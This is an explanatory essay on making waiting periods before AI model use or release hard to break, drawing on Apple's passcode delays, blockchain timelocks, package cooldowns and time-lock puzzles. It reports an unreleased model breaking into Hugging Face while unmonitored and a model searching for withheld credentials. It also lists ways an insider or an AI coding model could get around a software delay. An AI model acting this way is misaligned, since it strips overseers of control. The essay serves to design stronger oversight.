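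Companies have already relied on narrow readings. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental.

A more serious dispute followed in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already concluded that the framework "isn’t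 much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

### Breaking the rule

In the clearest documented case of a skipped review, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model. After the story appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

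In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team agreed that the tests met the company's commitments but called the schedule a mistake. OpenAI may not have breached its commitments, but a fixed minimum period for the tests would have made it clear whether it had.

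The Decoder mentions reports from the spring of 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that testers who once had months now had days. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated testing.

Anthropic disclosed a much smaller breach of its own. In 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. According to Anthropic (2026), the extra days produced better tests and the lapse posed minimal risk, which is plausible. But Anthropic then extended that deadline to six months. The change may have corrected a bad rule, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would also loosen a good rule after missing it.

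In the most damaging recent case, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during testing in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training and made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing power required.

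Thirty minutes is a short time to respond to an alert when the model misbehaves, but the alert does little to stop executives who decide to end a wait, because it goes to people who work for them.

These cases do not show how often companies would break a fixed wait, because hardly any company has had one. In the two cases from 2022 and 2024, outsiders heard about the event from employees, long afterward.

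### Who is the cashier?

The executives and directors who can authorize early use are the people in an AI company most like Whittelsey, the kidnapped Northampton cashier. Whittelsey had nothing to gain by opening the vault, but a chief executive who owns shares in the company may want to end the wait early and can cite outside pressure as a reason.

The pressure can come from investors and staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to refuse the chief executive, but they could not withstand the reaction from staff and investors when they used it.

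Rivals put pressure on a company by continuing their own work, as Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise shows. Governments can pressure a company more directly. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. The department had a reason to threaten Anthropic because the company had the power to drop the limits.

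By Schelling's reasoning, the company would be safer if it could not agree to cancel the wait and everyone knew it. Someone whose job did not depend on the company would have to interpret the rule. No executive could have the power to grant exceptions, and, as far as technology allows, no employee could have permission to run the model for the forbidden purpose. Any amendment would have to apply only to models that finished training after the company published it. The company could still abolish the wait for its next model, but it could not shorten a wait that had already begun.

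Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, controls on its internal use should bind everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". It recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

A contract could supply some of the missing force. Suppose that using a new model two weeks early is worth $500 million to a company, and that an outsider would detect a breach half the time. A company that deposits a bond with an independent trustee, and forfeits it if the trustee proves a breach, has no financial reason to cheat if

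0.5 × bond > $500 million,

so the bond must exceed $1 billion. The trustee would also have to be unable to return the money early, or the pressure would simply move there, as in Schelling's house sale.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators have some of the independence that this arrangement needs. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them regardless of what its rivals did. They are to check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.

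Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Like METR, Apollo points to the dangers of internal use before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. The point about procedures matters most for a waiting period, because no test of a model can show whether employees used it during the wait.

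Much depends on the terms of the evaluators' access. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give evaluators the same access as employees. The pilot program OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

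Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" but also Apollo's important right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

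Pilots this short could not check compliance with a permanent rule. A six-week visit could cover at most three 14-day waits, and only if the company finished three models in that time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Evaluators also have to report quickly. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. The company also asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. Either the review or the comments could arrive after a 14-day wait had ended. An embedded evaluator who noticed a breach on the second day could report it much sooner, but would still need somebody with the power to stop it.

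### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power. OpenAI (2025) says the committee dates from May 2024 and oversees major releases. The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

A nonprofit foundation controls that corporation, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California therefore had leverage, and they agreed not to oppose the reorganization in return for written conditions. One lets the committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, halt a release even if the model has met the company's own safety thresholds. Another requires the corporation's directors to set aside the shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security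 questions.

OpenAI's management cannot abolish the committee's power by editing a policy. If the company ignored the committee, the attorneys general could go to court, though an ordinary member of the public probably could not.

The committee can block a release, but if it does nothing, the model can still go out. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release. The committee's clearest power is over releases, so it may give less protection against early internal use. Its members also depend on the foundation's board for their seats, much as the judges who defied Spinoza's kings depended on those kings for theirs.

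### State laws and employees who speak up

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes some of a company's promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If a company put a 14-day wait in that framework, breaking the wait would be illegal, but the company could legally rewrite it as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

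A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that covers its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law, while a separate governance framework covers specific legal duties. Anthropic also addresses California's law in a separate document. A wait that appeared only in a voluntary policy might therefore be unenforceable.

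New York has passed a similar law, but state rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Employees are the most likely to notice if a company cuts the wait short. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These protections may not extend to an engineer who merely sees a colleague using the model too early, and they do not cover disclosures to the press. Anthropic's own policy is broader and lets any member of staff report a breach anonymously. At least one recipient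 must be outside the officer's chain of command, and a complaint about the officer can go to a director.

Protection matters because employees can lose money by speaking up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later described the Bing test, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the Vox report.

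### Could a court strike down the wait?

A federal law would take the decision away from the company, but the company could ask a court to suspend or overturn the law. It would probably argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Its chances of winning would depend on what the law delayed.

Publishing weights is the easiest to defend as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption software, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. The panel's reasoning fits weights less well than source code, because nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers.

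A second case favors the government. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that Congress was concerned with what the program did, not what it expressed.

Under that approach, the government would have to pass intermediate scrutiny, which means showing that the wait serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. It would therefore have to justify the length of the wait. In 2005 an appeals court struck down a rule in Dearborn, Michigan, that required 30 days' notice before a march, because the city had not shown that it needed that much time. A legislature that picked 30 days as a compromise between lobbyists would have a weaker case than one that had measured how long good tests take.

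A fixed wait has one legal advantage over a conditional gate. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court objected to a film censorship law that let officials hold up a film without a prompt decision by a judge. Judges distrust laws that let officials choose who may speak and when, and a fixed wait doesn't give officials that choice. But Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, which would bring back official discretion.

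A wait before internal research should be the easiest to defend. The company could still publish its ideas and even the model, and the law would restrict only one use of a powerful machine. The company could reply that the rule hampers scientific research, and no court has settled how far the Constitution protects such research. It could also argue that a phrase such as "significantly greater capabilities" is too vague to obey, so a law with a measurable threshold would be safer from that challenge.

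Courts sometimes treat a delay as an injury in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that New Mexico's seven-day wait for gun buyers probably violated the Second Amendment, even though the buyers would get their guns when it ended.

The company might be able to release a model without winning the case, because a judge can suspend a law while the arguments continue. If the company published the weights during the suspension and the government won a year later, the ruling would come too late to prevent that release. Congress could reduce this risk by sending challenges straight to an appeals court with a short deadline, though it could not stop the judges from suspending a law they thought unconstitutional.

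## Why can a software delay be patched, and what happened when one was?

A computer can enforce a waiting period with a few lines of code that store an opening date, check the computer's clock and refuse requests until that date has passed. People with the right access can change the date, the clock or the code, whereas the equivalent parts in Sargent's vault sat behind a steel door.

An administrator can get around a software delay by editing the opening date, setting the clock forward or replacing the program with one that skips the check. Copying whatever the program protects to a computer that doesn't run it may be even easier. Each of these might take only minutes, so by the earlier test of forcing time and response time, the delay holds only if somebody can stop them that quickly.

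Engineers usually protect the program with a digital signature. The manufacturer computes the signature from the program using a secret number, its signing key, and builds the device to run only programs with a valid signature. Changing even one character of the program makes the signature invalid. The program can also get the time from a source that the people waiting do not control, which protects the clock. Both methods stop outsiders from tampering, but whoever holds the signing key can still replace the program, and whoever runs the time source can still change the time.

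### The iPhone's wait between guesses

After several wrong passcodes, an iPhone makes the user wait before trying again. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* gives the current schedule, which rises from one minute after the fourth wrong guess to eight hours after the ninth. After the tenth, the phone erases its data if the owner has chosen that option. Otherwise, it locks until someone connects it to a computer. A thief therefore gets ten guesses, with waits that total 12 hours and 21 minutes, and has a 0.1% chance of guessing a randomly chosen four-digit code.

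The phone takes about 80 milliseconds to check each guess. Without the waits and the limit on guesses, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

The FBI asked for such a patch in 2016 to get into an iPhone 5c that Syed Farook's employer had issued to him. Farook and Tashfeen Malik had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. On February 16, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. Apple would have to write a version of its operating system without the delays or the automatic erasure, so that the FBI could try every passcode by computer.

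Even if the FBI had written this software itself, the phone would have rejected it, because an iPhone runs only an operating system that Apple has signed. Because only Apple held the signing key, thieves and police could not remove the delay, but Apple could, and a court could order it to do so. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) complained in its motion that Apple had designed its products to let technology control access instead of the law. But it argued that Apple should have to remove the delay because it "retains the technical ability to comply."

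Apple refused. It called what the government wanted a "dangerous power", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). It argued that the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders needed for their work, did not allow the government to conscript a company. It also warned that other people would exploit the software once it existed.

The case ended without a decision on that question. On March 21, the government asked the court to delay the hearing because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A week later, the government reported that it had gotten into the phone and no longer needed Apple's help.

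So Apple could have used its key to remove the delay, and it told the court this would take a small team two to four weeks. Someone else got past the phone's protections without the key, 41 days after the order. A signature stops other people from replacing a program, but it doesn't fix mistakes in the program. The delay could also have been removed without anyone noticing, because the FBI had the phone. The public learned so much about the attempt largely because Apple fought the order openly. A secret order, or an employee with access to the key, might have led to the same result without the public finding out.

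Apple had already begun moving the delay out of the main operating system. According to Apple's security guide, which Gruber (2016) quoted during the dispute, newer phones enforced the delays in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own software. The first iPhone with a Secure Enclave was the 5s, which went on sale the same day as the 5c.

Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes several protections against tampering. The Enclave runs only signed software, and its circuits stop if someone pushes the voltage or clock speed outside a safe range. Restarting the phone during a delay makes the current wait start over. Since fall 2020, new models have had a separate storage chip that counts guesses. It raises the count before it checks a guess, so cutting the power after a wrong answer should not restore the attempt.

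Apple still signs the Enclave's software, so it could shorten the delays in an ordinary update. But on newer phones, some of the keys that decrypt the owner's data depend on a hash of that software. Apple designed this to help prevent access to the data if someone changes the system without the owner's permission. It should also make it harder for Apple to remove the delay from a locked phone held as police evidence.

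### Timelocks on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. Some smart contracts hold hundreds of millions of dollars for their users. Developers sometimes need to change a contract, for example to correct a mistake, but anyone who can change it may also be able to make it pay all the money to themselves.

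A timelock is a smart contract that holds this power and delays its use.

1. An administrator puts a proposed change in a queue. Anyone can read exactly what it would do.

2. A minimum delay runs, often of a day or more. Nobody can make the change during this time, but someone with the right authority can cancel it.

3. When the delay ends, the administrator can carry out the change exactly as it appeared in the queue.

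In common designs, changes to the delay must also wait out the delay, so an administrator who wants to cut it from two days to zero must queue that change and wait two days. The contract gets the time from the blockchain, so the administrator can't set the clock forward either.

A timelock gives users time to leave before a bad change takes effect, but it does not prevent the change. Someone who sees a queued change that would empty the contract can withdraw their money first. This works only if somebody is reading the queue and withdrawals remain open.

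The delay also holds up urgent repairs, so Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, had an emergency path. According to Halborn's *Explained*, users who held two-thirds of the votes could approve a change and put it into effect after 24 hours, bypassing the standard process. LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit* gives the standard wait as seven days.

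In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to themselves and waited out the 24-hour delay. The attacker then took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. Within that transaction, the attacker used the money to get two-thirds of the votes, carried out the proposal and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*.

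The emergency path had a one-day delay, but it came before the vote was decided. Anyone could read the proposal during that day, but once it won, nobody had time to respond. A one-day wait after the vote would have let users withdraw their money and let the developers block the theft. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that the developers could pause the contract, which they did after the money was gone.

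The missing wait was only part of the cause. Veridise blames the way the contract counted votes, which let someone hold a majority for a single transaction, and notes that the program ran as written. Beanstalk had paid for a security audit. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, but the developers disputed this. AI testers who receive an early checkpoint face the same problem, since the released model may differ from the one they tested.

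In 2026, Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost even more with no delay in place. A five-member Security Council controlled its most powerful functions. BlockSec reports that any two members could approve a change, which took effect at once because the timelock was set to zero. According to Blockaid's *$285M Gone*, Drift had adopted this arrangement around March 27, when it changed the council's membership.

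Five days later, an attacker took over the council's powers and stole about $280 million. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) quotes Drift's statement that the attack involved "durable nonces". A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within minutes, but a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone uses it. Blockaid says the attacker obtained a signed transaction from a member of the new council on March 30 and used it on April 1.

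A two-day timelock would have given the other members a chance to see the takeover in the queue and cancel it. Blockaid has a reason to stress the missing safeguards, since it sells a service that it says could have prevented the theft, but BlockSec also reports that the delay was zero. But a timelock alone might not have been enough. Nobody stopped Beanstalk's malicious proposal, even though it was public for a day.

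A safer emergency power would let someone stop the contract immediately but not change it or move its money. An attacker who stole that power could lock users out, but this could usually be reversed. Repairs that need new code would still have to wait.

### A week's wait for new software

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of software that other people write and publish in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Many companies use tools that install new versions automatically, so an attacker who steals a package author's password can publish a malicious version and reach thousands of companies. On March 31, 2026, someone did this to axios, a popular JavaScript package. The first known infection came 89 seconds after the malicious version was published.

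A company can protect itself by refusing any version that has been public for less than, say, seven days. Programmers call this a cooldown. It works because security firms and other users examine new versions, and the registry removes the malicious ones, usually within hours.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours.

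| Count by | Attacks counted | What a wait would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 malicious releases | 36 with a one-day wait, 40 with a seven-day wait |
| William Woodruff, a security engineer | 10 attacks | 8 with a seven-day wait |
| Bruno Jurković, a developer | 5 attacks in 2026 | All 5 with a one-day wait |

Woodruff's figure comes from *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026), and Jurković's comes from *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026). The counts overlap, since at least two of them include the axios attack. They also cover only attacks that people found, and mostly ones they found quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that a wait does little against malicious code that stays dormant. In 2024, for example, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, went unnoticed for about five weeks.

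The first day provides most of the benefit. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, extending the wait from one day to seven stopped only four more releases. A longer wait allows time to catch problems that take longer to discover, but it also delays ordinary improvements.

Jurković's company gives an idea of how disruptive a delay is. In October 2026 it began sending employees' package downloads through a proxy, a server between the company and the registries. In its first 12 days, the proxy blocked 71 downloads, about six a day, because the versions were less than a week old. The ones Jurković looked at were all harmless. Each blocked download probably caused little trouble, because the previous version usually still works. Researchers who have to use last month's AI model are in a similar position, though they might lose more by waiting.

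Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait depend on others who don't, so if everyone waited a week, malicious versions would go undetected for a week longer. The attacks that Jurković lists support both sides. A security company reported the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, 26 minutes after it began, and such companies can examine a package without using it in their products. But users of Lightning, a Python package, raised the alarm about the attack on it.

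Strangers can inspect a new software package because it is already public, but only people with access can examine an AI model during a wait before internal use. If the company doesn't give outsiders access, a longer wait won't bring in more people to find the model's faults.

### Letting urgent fixes through

Waiting a week to install a new version of a package is dangerous if that version repairs a flaw criminals are already exploiting. In July, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that Dependabot, the code-sharing site's tool for updating packages, would wait three days before proposing a new version but would propose security updates immediately. An update counts as a security update if it repairs a flaw on a public list of known flaws, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a malicious version a security fix.

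Other tools let the user decide whether to skip the wait. Thinkst's *Introducing Package Proxy* (2026) describes a proxy with a ten-day wait that npm users can skip with an explicit command to repair known flaws. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows users how to override the wait for a single installation. These exceptions are convenient, but they rely on the judgment of users who are in a hurry.

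An urgent fix can also look like an attack. The npm tool pnpm offers a separate check that rejects a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. In July 2023, the maintainers of the semver package fixed a security flaw in an older version and published the fix by hand, so the check rejects it as a possible takeover. Santos-Grueiro found 994 projects that had made an exception for this fix.

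The scope of an exception also matters. Attackers and the real maintainers each published an update to an older version of axios, and the check rejects both. Exempting only the maintainers' update keeps a project protected, but exempting the whole package also lets in the attackers' version. The auditor design for AI models avoids this mistake by releasing one named checkpoint for one incident.

### Who can turn off a package wait?

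The programmer the wait protects can usually turn it off in seconds by editing a settings file. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, a help page for customers whose downloads fail, gives the setting that does this. Colleagues who review changes to that file might notice, but probably nobody will if the setting is only on the programmer's own laptop.

The wait can also fail without anyone removing it. AWS says that older versions of pip, the standard Python installer, silently ignore the setting. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that had written "default" instead of "default-days". Its settings file appeared to impose a four-day wait, but Dependabot delayed nothing.

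Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects during the ten months after GitHub introduced the option. Only 135 of them, or 9%, used it. None had given it up completely by the end, although three had turned it off temporarily while investigating why Dependabot wasn't working. Few projects chose the wait, but those that did mostly kept it, which is a good argument for making a wait the default, as GitHub has since done.

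Jurković chose a proxy because a setting protects only the project that contains it and may never take effect on a colleague's laptop. The proxy covers most of the company's downloads and records who made each one. Its administrator could still remove the wait in minutes, but an ordinary programmer could not, and the log would help colleagues find out what had been downloaded.

### What this means for a delay inside an AI company

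OpenAI's use of package waits shows how a delay can fail even when the company wants it. On March 31, 2026, the malicious version of axios got into an automated process that signed OpenAI's Mac apps and had access to a certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that nobody had set a minimum age for new packages in that process. OpenAI thought the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it as a precaution.

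The company then started adding waits to its systems. Six weeks later, malicious packages from the TanStack attack reached two employees' computers that did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers stole a small number of credentials from code repositories that also contained signing certificates, so the company had to replace certificates again. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse after either attack.

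Nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from skipping this wait, yet six weeks were not enough to apply it everywhere. If a new model had to wait before helping to build its successor, the wait would have to cover every computer that could run the model, and some of the people it restricted would want to get around it.

Suppose an AI company writes such a wait into the system that assigns research jobs to its chips. The system checks each model's opening date and rejects any research job that would use the model before that date. Insiders could get around the wait in several ways.

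| Way around the wait | Who could do it? | What would make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's opening date | An administrator | An outside auditor keeps the official date |
| Set the clock forward | An administrator | The system gets the time from outside the company |
| Replace the program that checks the date | Whoever can change or sign it | Any change also needs an outsider's signature |
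| Run a copy of the weights on another system | Anyone who can copy them | The company keeps few copies and monitors all its chips |
| Describe a research job as safety testing | The researcher | An auditor examines a sample of jobs |

An AI model that writes the company's code might try to change the program that enforces the delay, much as early versions of Claude Mythos searched for withheld login credentials.

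Signing the program would stop most employees from changing it, but the company would hold the signing key, as Apple did. Requiring several signatures has the same weakness as dual control of a vault. Drift required two, and the attacker got both. In a company, all the signers may report to the chief executive.

The company could adopt the timelock's rule that any change to the delay must wait at least as long as the delay itself. It could still let any member of its safety staff stop a model immediately, because misuse of that power would only cause a delay.

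But this rule would be part of the same software, so someone could patch it too. A timelock on a blockchain is hard to patch because thousands of computers belonging to other people run it and reject transactions that break its rules. An AI company owns or rents the computers that would enforce its waiting period, and its staff administer them. The company can therefore remove the delay as quickly as its engineers can change the code, unless an outsider controls something the model needs to run.

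## Can cryptography or hardware create a delay that no insider can remove?

To use a model, a company needs the model's weights in readable form and chips to run them on. An outsider could in principle control either one. Cryptography can make the weights unreadable without a key and delay access to the key. Hardware can keep the chips from working without an outsider's permission.

### Hiding a key behind a long calculation

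In 1993 Timothy May asked on a mailing list how to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it before a set time. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed one answer, the time-lock puzzle, which is a calculation that takes a roughly known time and reveals a key at the end. The paper suggested using these puzzles for sealed auction bids, diaries that stay closed for fifty years, and a scheme that would let a government read private messages only after a fixed period.

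One way to delay a reader is to encrypt the message with a short key and throw the key away, so that the reader has to try every possible key. The delay is unpredictable, because a thousand computers can search a thousand times as fast as one, and a lucky reader may find the key in the first minute. Rivest and colleagues wanted a calculation in which each step needs the result of the step before. They chose repeated squaring modulo n, which means squaring a number, dividing by n, and repeating with the remainder.

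1. The maker picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n.

2. She estimates how many squarings a second the reader's computer can do, S. For a delay of T seconds, she sets the number of squarings at t = T × S.

3. She encrypts the message with an ordinary random key, K.

4. She picks a random number a and hides K by adding the result of squaring a, t times over:

   C = K + a^(2^t) (mod n).

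5. She publishes n, a, t, C and the encrypted message, and erases p and q.

The reader does the t squarings, subtracts the result from C and gets K. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles*, an engineer's post on the trading firm's blog, repeats a small example in which n = 11 × 23 = 253, a = 2 and t = 10. Starting from 2, the ten squarings leave remainders of 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. If C is 100, the key is 100 − 71 = 29.

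Each remainder is calculated from the one before it, so dividing the steps among ten machines saves no time. Rivest and colleagues compared this to having a baby, which two women cannot do in 4.5 months. Several processors can share the work within a single squaring, but this gains little. In *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, Boneh, Bünz and Fisch cite a proof that any general shortcut built only from basic arithmetic on the remainders would also be a way to factor n into its primes, which is extremely hard when n is large. A shortcut that uses other methods is still conceivable.

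Anyone who knows the primes can skip the wait. The powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 220 matters. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves 144. Since 2^144 is 2^128 × 2^16, whose remainders, 36 and 9, are already in the list, the answer is the remainder of 36 × 9 = 324 after division by 253, which is 71. This saves little work in this example, but the shortened exponent stays below 220 however large t is.

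The maker needs this shortcut because without it, creating a 30-day puzzle would take her 30 days. She therefore always starts out able to open the puzzle at once. The puzzle binds her only if she erases the primes, and nobody else can check that she did. An AI company that made its own puzzle could still have the release code, so an outsider would have to make it.

### From a 30-day puzzle to a 35-year one

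At a million squarings a second, a 30-day puzzle needs

30 × 86,400 × 1,000,000 = 2,592,000,000,000,

or about 2.6 trillion squarings. Someone who knows the primes of a typical n, about 600 digits long, needs only about 3,000 multiplications, which take a few thousandths of a second.

A reader who doesn't have the primes but has hardware ten times as fast opens the 30-day puzzle in three days. The maker could prevent this by requiring 26 trillion squarings, but then anyone with the slower machine would wait 300 days. She therefore has to guess the speed of the fastest machine anyone might use. An AI company can't save time by buying more machines, but it can afford to design a faster one.

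In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when somebody solved a puzzle that Ron Rivest had set. The puzzle, known as LCS35, required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Rivest expected it to last 35 years, assuming that chips would get about 13 times faster by 2012 and perhaps five times faster again by 2034.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on April 15, 2019, about 15 years early. He ran the computation for three and a half years on an ordinary personal computer's processor, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. Rivest (2019) records in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that a second team finished on May 10 after only two months. The team used a better squaring method on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a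 particular task.

Fabrot and the other team both did all 80 trillion squarings, but each squaring took much less time than Rivest had predicted. The other team was also about 20 times faster than Fabrot, although they finished within a month of each other. A 30-day puzzle designed for Fabrot's computer would have delayed the other team by a day and a half.

Better knowledge of the fastest hardware has probably narrowed the uncertainty since then. Engineers have competed to build the fastest squaring circuit, and MIT's replacement puzzle, issued in 2019, should last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. But custom chips can still make a large difference. In *We're going to ludicrous speed* (2023), the blockchain company Chia forecast that its own chips would run a similar calculation three to four times as fast as the best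 existing machines, which would shorten a 30-day wait to between eight and ten days.

A puzzle also resembles a time-delay lock more than a time lock, because the delay begins only when someone starts the calculation. If someone waits five years to start a ten-year puzzle, the answer arrives after about fifteen years. A computer has to work on the puzzle throughout the delay, so Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles best suited to waits of less than a month.

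### Proving that the time has passed

Only someone with the primes can quickly check an answer to a time-lock puzzle. A verifiable delay function (VDF) removes this limit. It is a calculation that takes a set number of steps in sequence and gives exactly one answer, along with a short proof that anyone can check quickly.

*Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the purpose of a VDF with a lottery that draws its winning number from closing stock prices. A trader could rig the lottery by nudging a few prices in the last seconds of trading. If the organizers derive the number from the prices using a VDF that takes an hour to compute, the trader can't find out how a nudge would change the number until long after the market has closed.

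Benjamin Wesolowski devised one of the two best-known proofs. Suppose someone claims to have started with a number g, squared it T times in a row, and reached h.

1. The checker picks a random prime number, ℓ.

2. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient k and a remainder r, and sends the checker π = g^k.

3. The checker works out r independently and accepts the claim if π^ℓ × g^r = h.

The test works because kℓ + r equals 2^T, so both sides are the same power of g. In the small example, 2^T is 1,024. If the checker picks 7 as ℓ, then 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, and the prover sends the remainder of 2^146, which is 31. The checker computes 31^7 × 2^2 and gets 71, which matches. For a 30-day calculation, finding r takes about 40 multiplications instead of 2.6 trillion squarings, and the rest of the check is also short.

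Krzysztof Pietrzak's method repeatedly halves the problem. The prover reveals the value halfway through, which splits one long claim into two claims half as long. The checker uses a random number to combine these into a single claim, and the prover and checker repeat the process until only one squaring is left. For 2.6 trillion squarings, this takes about 41 rounds.

Neither proof is sound if the prover knows the secret structure that the primes reveal, so somebody has to choose n without letting the prover learn that structure. No one can be certain that a calculation is truly sequential, either. One candidate, MinRoot, uses a different kind of calculation, and researchers later found that many processors working together could speed it up.

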